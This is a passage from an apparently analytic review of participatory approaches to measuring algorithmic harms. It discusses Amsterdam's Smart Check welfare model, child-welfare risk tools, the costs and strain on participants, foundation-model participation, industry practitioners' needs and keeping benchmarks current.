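Pandey and Saxena say that Oakland moved the trap from acknowledging opposition to obeying the law. That makes the theory hard to refute, since any remaining problem counts as the trap in a new place. They do say they would be wrong if a public system became accountable to a community through good co-design alone, with no outside legal authority, but they found no such system in the literature they reviewed.

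The Amsterdam case supports a weaker version of their argument. The city's longer account, which its staff could write as they liked, includes the demand to stop in full. The demand is missing from the register entry, which has set headings for purpose, data and risk management but none for objections.

### What affected families asked for instead

Stapleton and colleagues worked independently of any agency, so they could ask whether child-welfare models should exist. They held seven online workshops in the United States with 35 people, mostly parents whom an agency had investigated and people who worked in the system. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed.

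Many participants wanted the data used to evaluate the child welfare agency instead of families. One, who ran a private agency and had been in foster care herself, said that if a family has had six open cases, the agency has failed to help it six times. In the models, those cases count as facts about the family. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, found support for her view in caseworkers' notes, which showed that the system itself put families at risk through heavy surveillance and a lack of say in decisions.

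Other proposals included smaller caseloads, giving the money spent on models directly to families, and a tool to show teachers and other mandated reporters when not to call the hotline. Some people would let a model allocate help, but others feared that asking for help would bring more surveillance.

Rejecting the model didn't always mean rejecting the agency. One parent wanted to reform the agency and abolish the models, while two people who worked in child welfare wanted to abolish the agency and keep the models. Stapleton and colleagues recruited participants through contacts and a parents' organization. Few were former foster youth and none were children, so the sample can't show what everyone affected thinks. The researchers also admit that agencies had no reason to listen, because the study was done without one.

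### Does measuring a system make it legitimate?

Some opponents would refuse even to help design a measure. A score implies that some level of harm is acceptable, and people arguing about that level have stopped arguing about whether the system should exist. The agency can also cite opponents' help as support for the system. Amsterdam did something similar when it called participation crucial after rejecting the council's main advice. Opponents will also find it harder to object to a system that passes a test they helped write.

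Others would take part because evidence can get a system shut down. Groot Wassink acted on the results of the pilot, well over a year after he was advised to stop. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports that Los Angeles County, Illinois and Oregon dropped predictive programs because of worse outcomes for families and racial bias. Even in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops, where most people opposed the models, some participants asked for regular evaluations before and after launch in case agencies kept using the models.

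Opponents don't always need evidence. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organized to block an algorithm for predicting which children might enter the juvenile justice system. Opponents can also get evidence without helping an agency. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists wrote their own tests of Smart Check, city staff ran them on the confidential data, and the city sent back the totals. The journalists found the bias against parents without endorsing anything. But they depended on the city's goodwill, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

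Whether people who reject a system help to measure it should depend on their objection. Someone who opposes a tool because she expects it to discriminate has good reason to help test it, since the result could prove her right or change her mind. But if she thinks the state has no business scoring people in this way, she gains little from a better test and risks appearing to endorse the tool. Agencies could make the decision easier by agreeing in writing that helping to measure a system doesn't count as approving it.

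### A record of refusal

Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish demands not to deploy a system. A risk measure could carry such a record next to its score. For Smart Check, it might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who answered? | The Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and advocates |
| What did they advise? | Stop the experiment (March 2022) |
| Why? | Discriminatory variables, disproportionate use of personal data, no democratic control |
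| What would change their answer? | Unknown |
| What did the city do? | Removed age and other variables, then ran a pilot in 2023 |
| How did it end? | The alderman stopped it in November 2023 because he couldn't rule out discrimination |

The fourth question matters most for anyone designing a measure. If the council had said it would accept a model that wrongly flagged fewer people in every group the council named, the city could have tested for that. If it had said that nothing would change its answer, the city would have known that more testing couldn't settle the dispute.

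Surveys also need to let people reject every option. Suppose an office asks 100 claimants to choose between two screening tools, and 35 choose tool A, 25 choose tool B and 40 write "neither" in the margin. If the office drops those 40 answers as invalid, it can report that 58% of claimants prefer tool A. If it prints "neither" as an option and reports all the answers, "neither" comes first.

Such a record could become one more form to complete and ignore, as Pandey and Saxena's theory would predict. To prevent that, a rule could require elected politicians to vote after a refusal before the agency continues. Amsterdam's city councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had set for the pilot to begin. The Participation Council had advised against it a year earlier. A vote in spring 2022 might have gone either way, but it would have required the councillors to decide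 whether the city should score applicants at all.

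## Money, time, strain and scale

Even when claimants accept a tool and an office wants their help in measuring it, the work costs money and takes time from people who may have little to spare. The finished measure then has to suit the companies meant to use it, and somebody has to keep it up to date.

### What it costs

For *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, researchers spent about 95 minutes with each of 18 people and gave each a $20 voucher. Studying one credit model in one setting therefore took about 28.5 hours of contact and $360 in vouchers. Participants received about $12.60 an hour, slightly more than the $10 or less that Dai describes as typical of academic studies.

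The participants' vouchers were probably a small part of the cost. The researchers also piloted the sessions, built the software, refined it in a design workshop and wrote code during sessions for ideas it couldn't handle. If each hour with a participant takes four more hours of preparation and analysis, and a researcher costs $50 an hour, staff time would cost about $7,100. Doubling the value of the vouchers would then add only 5% to the total. Seeing people in groups would save much more than cutting their pay. Three groups of six would need less than five hours of contact, but participants would influence one another, and one researcher couldn't turn six people's ideas into code at once.

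Pay also varies a lot within projects. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson and colleagues ran hour-long workshops with 27 people. Participants in Britain got £75 and those in India got 500 rupees, or about £4.60. This sixteenfold gap is larger than the difference in prices between the two countries.

For the Indian health benchmark Samiksha, Hamna and colleagues paid workers 10 rupees for each question they wrote or translated. The 1,590 questions cost 15,900 rupees, less than $200. The five civil-society organizations that shaped the topics received no payment. They were keen to help but could spare only a few hour-long sessions, so the researchers kept the interviews short and gave the longer tasks to the workers. That was a sensible use of the organizations' time, but not paying them still breaks the rule of "no free labor"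 proposed at the workshop that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe.

Researchers can find it difficult to pay community partners. According to the workshop report, American funding agencies have an established way to pay students but restrict payments to partners who are neither students nor academics. The report recommends giving communities money directly. Pay can also pressure people, since someone who needs the money to feed her family may not feel free to refuse. An office could reduce the pressure by paying claimants for turning up, whatever they choose to disclose. It would also need to make sure the fee didn't reduce their benefits.

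Finding participants takes work too. Kim, Balloli and colleagues write that identifying and reaching all the relevant groups is a practical challenge for participatory projects. Johnson and colleagues drew on their own networks, which is quick but tends to miss people the researchers don't know. Delgado and colleagues found that when money and time run short, projects often use human or algorithmic stand-ins for participants.

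### Strain and fatigue

Building a benchmark from people's accounts means somebody has to read them. Felkner and colleagues describe coders spending hours on detailed accounts of violence and hatred toward their own communities. The work is often triggering for coders with similar experiences, and exhausting and depressing even for the others. The researchers compare it to content moderation, which can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. But they didn't measure the coders' distress, and coding a few hundred survey responses involves much less exposure than moderating full-time.

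GPT-3.5 made too many errors to take over this work, and someone would have to check even a newer model's output against the accounts. A model could instead just sort the answers by how violent they are, so that coders could choose when to read the worst ones and divide them among themselves.

Participants need protection as well. Felkner and colleagues warned respondents of the risks and let them skip questions or leave at any time, and Samiksha's workers could skip topics. These precautions cost almost nothing, but they don't help people who are tired of being asked.

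Besides the lack of pay, many community members at Venkatasubramanian and colleagues' workshop complained that researchers kept asking for their input and then ignored it. One had written a careful, unpaid review of an academic paper about sex workers, explaining the harm it could do, but the paper was published with none of the suggested changes. Researchers had named another participant's organization as a collaborator in a funding proposal without ever contacting it. The organizers had invited people with experience of such problems, so these stories don't show how common the problems are.

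Participants also objected to funding research on harms that communities already know about, when those communities need help addressing them. Yet the same report defends detailed studies of harm even if they offer no solution. An office can respect both views by reading what claimants' groups have recorded and asking new questions only where there are gaps.

University ethics boards may not catch these problems. *Community Harm Risk Assessment Review Board and a Reflective Praxis Guide* (McGee, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) argues that such boards follow a medical model and overlook harm to communities. At two conference sessions, researchers and evaluators gave examples of this harm, such as making people provide data before they can get a service. A welfare office could easily and unintentionally lead claimants to think they must answer a survey to keep their payments. McGee and colleagues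 propose a separate board to review the risk of harm to communities, but they report no results from one. Such a board could also place another demand on the same people's time.

### One model, many places

Participation works best when people can discuss a particular system in a setting they know. A foundation model, which developers adapt for many tasks, has no particular setting. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that this limits how far affected people can shape such a model directly, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling".

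Suresh and colleagues reviewed projects that asked people to rate a model's answers, propose rules for it or look for its faults. Most of these projects gave participants little power. In one, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, but its developers kept only those with high public agreement. Suresh and colleagues give two reasons why participants' power is limited. Companies have little incentive to share control, and general questions make poor use of what people know. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but she has no special knowledge of whether it is more important for a chatbot to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

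The second reason applies less to measures than to models, because even if a company releases one model to everybody, each community can test it differently. But if a hundred communities each ran an exercise the size of the credit study, they would need a total of 2,850 hours of contact.

Suresh and colleagues propose sharing some of this work through a middle layer. The foundation is the general model. Above it is a "subfloor" of data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care, run by organizations like nonprofits or unions. The "surface" is a particular use, such as a hospital's software for transcribing appointments. Patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects and agree on which errors to test for, so that each hospital wouldn't have to start from scratch. Local patients and staff would then add their own tests or decide against using the software. The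 division of labor is sensible, but the case studies are hypothetical, and someone would have to pay for the middle layer.

Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) call for participation by specific communities that have concrete problems and a stake in the outcome, including ownership of data or models. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) examines the tension between the two. Young, who also worked on Suresh and colleagues' paper, argues elsewhere that the tension can be resolved because affected people can direct developers to real problems.

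Johnson and colleagues tried a different way to scale up, in which a community writes the scoring guide and an AI model applies it. Participants discussed pictures of six objects, such as a guide cane used by blind people and a snake boat from Kerala. The researchers turned their comments into yes-or-no criteria. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and no curved handle. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion. A member of the research team and GPT-4o then each scored 50 new pictures of every object.

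GPT-4o agreed with the human on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. But so few pictures passed that rejecting every one would often have matched the human's judgments better.

| Object | Human passed | GPT-4o passed | Agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
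| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (snake boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The human judge rejected all 50 pictures of snake boats, while GPT-4o passed about one in six. GPT-4o judged color well but shape badly, such as whether dots formed a valid braille character. It is an old model and a current one would probably do better, but each new judge needs a similar check, including on the few pictures that should pass.

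The researchers also had GPT-4o write criteria. Its list for the saree overlapped heavily with the community's, but its list for the braille notetaker required a visual display, which is no use to a blind person. It might be cheaper to show people a model's draft and spend most of the workshop on the objects the model gets wrong, but they might correct the draft's mistakes without noticing what it left out.

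Communities can also share software while keeping their own questions. *MonitrLLM* (2026) offers a browser extension and a server that a community can run itself, with report forms it can adapt to its own idea of success. In a pilot, the information users added about their conversations revealed things that the transcripts alone didn't. Sharing the software removes much of the programming, but someone still has to recruit people, run the server and interpret the reports.

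### What companies need from a measure

Even a well-made measure may go unused. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who check language-model systems for harms such as stereotyping. All of them had run into problems that kept them from using published tests. According to an earlier report on the same interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), 11 doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to, and 11 found them too general for their own products. Three mentioned data licenses or security, and two had no time to search for a suitable test.

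The interviewees also wanted results they could act on. One asked at what point a score becomes "problematic", and many tests have no stated threshold. Another, whose company preferred a short list of cases the system must always pass, didn't know how to get "the 30 cases that should not fail" from a large benchmark. Affected people could help with both problems. For example, claimants could choose the 30 conversations that a benefits chatbot must never get wrong, which would be more useful to such a company than thousands of sentence pairs.

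But practitioners' needs can conflict with affected people's interests. Some interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to fix. The people harmed may most want those harms measured, because the results could be a reason not to release the system.

Outsiders also struggle to get access to companies. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview. Many of the people they approached cited confidentiality. The 12 who took part may therefore be unusual, and the study's counts don't show how common each problem is across the industry.

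Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts about public participation. The practitioners mostly liked the idea, but often nobody at their company was responsible for it or rewarded for it. One was told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Companies also had reasons not to publish their methods, since doing so could give away intellectual property or attract bad publicity.

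Schedules affected what kind of participation was possible. Product teams could ask focused questions about a particular product, but they usually had deadlines and asked a narrow group of likely users whether it was easy to use. Research teams had more time, but their questions could be too vague. One interviewee recalled an unfocused public discussion of AI's benefits and harms that the company didn't find useful.

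These interviews ended in January 2023, and there is little newer evidence. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies up to August 2025, found that most of them didn't focus on generative AI and that access to practitioners was still a major constraint. Nearly all of the eight computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) were skeptical of leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. They relied more on colleagues and their own experience. If buyers do the same, a community's measure may spread faster through people who have used it than through a published ranking.

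People can design a measure without seeing anything secret, which gives it an advantage over a product. Claimants could agree on harms and test cases before a company has a new model, and the company could then run the test in the last weeks before release. The claimants would still need the company to promise to publish the result. Most of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought regulation could encourage participation, and two pointed to patient involvement in the approval of American medical devices. One warned that companies would look for ways around any rules.

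### Keeping a measure up to date

A published test can end up in the text developers use to train new models. A model trained on the questions may then score well without being safer. Half of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees were uncomfortable using public tests for this reason, and some used them only as inspiration for private ones.

One remedy is to keep some questions secret. Suppose a community writes 200 questions, publishes a random half and keeps the rest secret. If a model passes 95 of the public questions but only 80 of the secret ones, it was probably trained on the public half or something very like it, since chance would rarely produce such a large gap. But outsiders can't check whether secret questions are fair, so a panel of community members should be able to inspect them. Testing a model on a company's servers also shows the company the questions, so the panel would need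 either an agreement that the company won't keep them or a supply of new ones.

Tests also go out of date without any cheating. One question that health organizations shared with Samiksha's researchers was about which days pregnant women get check-ups under a particular public scheme. A correct answer becomes wrong when the timetable changes. The meaning of words changes too. Harvey and colleagues note that lists of banned words can silence groups that have reclaimed a slur.

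Some measures last longer than others. Johnson and colleagues showed participants pictures from two models, but the resulting criteria also revealed meaningful errors in pictures from newer models, probably because they describe what a real guide cane looks like, which changes slowly, rather than a particular model's mistakes.

Revising a test can eventually cost as much as building it. If a test costs $30,000 to build and a fifth of its questions go out of date each year, replacing them at the same cost per question takes $6,000 a year of the community's money, or another $30,000 over five years. Research grants are poorly suited to funding revisions because projects often count as finished when the report comes out, a complaint people made at McGee and colleagues' sessions. The companies whose models are tested could pay, but if they pay the community directly, the community may hesitate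 to make the test harder. A fee collected by a regulator would avoid some of that pressure.

### Fitting one community or comparing systems

Harvey and colleagues point out that the more closely a measure fits one setting, the harder it is to adapt to others. Johnson and colleagues warn that their criteria for a guide cane apply to Britain, and that people in Tanzania might choose different ones. But if every community writes its own test, nobody can tell whether a model scoring 80% in one place is safer than a model scoring 70% in another.

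Harvey and colleagues recommend building measures from separate parts that users can change. For example, every city could ask benefits chatbots the same 20 questions and add 10 of its own. Suppose that in one city, chatbot X passes 16 shared questions and 5 local ones, while chatbot Y passes 15 shared and 8 local. X scores higher on the shared questions (80% to 75%), but Y scores higher on all 30 (77% to 70%). A national regulator can compare cities only on the shared questions, but this city should probably buy Y.

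Companies will work hardest on whatever appears in the national ranking, so the choice of shared questions matters. Communities will find it easiest to agree on questions about harms that nobody disputes. Johnson and colleagues left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. If the shared questions leave out disputed harms in the same way, a small group's concerns may appear only in the local part, where a company can ignore them with little consequence. A city can give the company a reason to address them by refusing to buy any chatbot that fails the local questions, even if it ranks well nationally.
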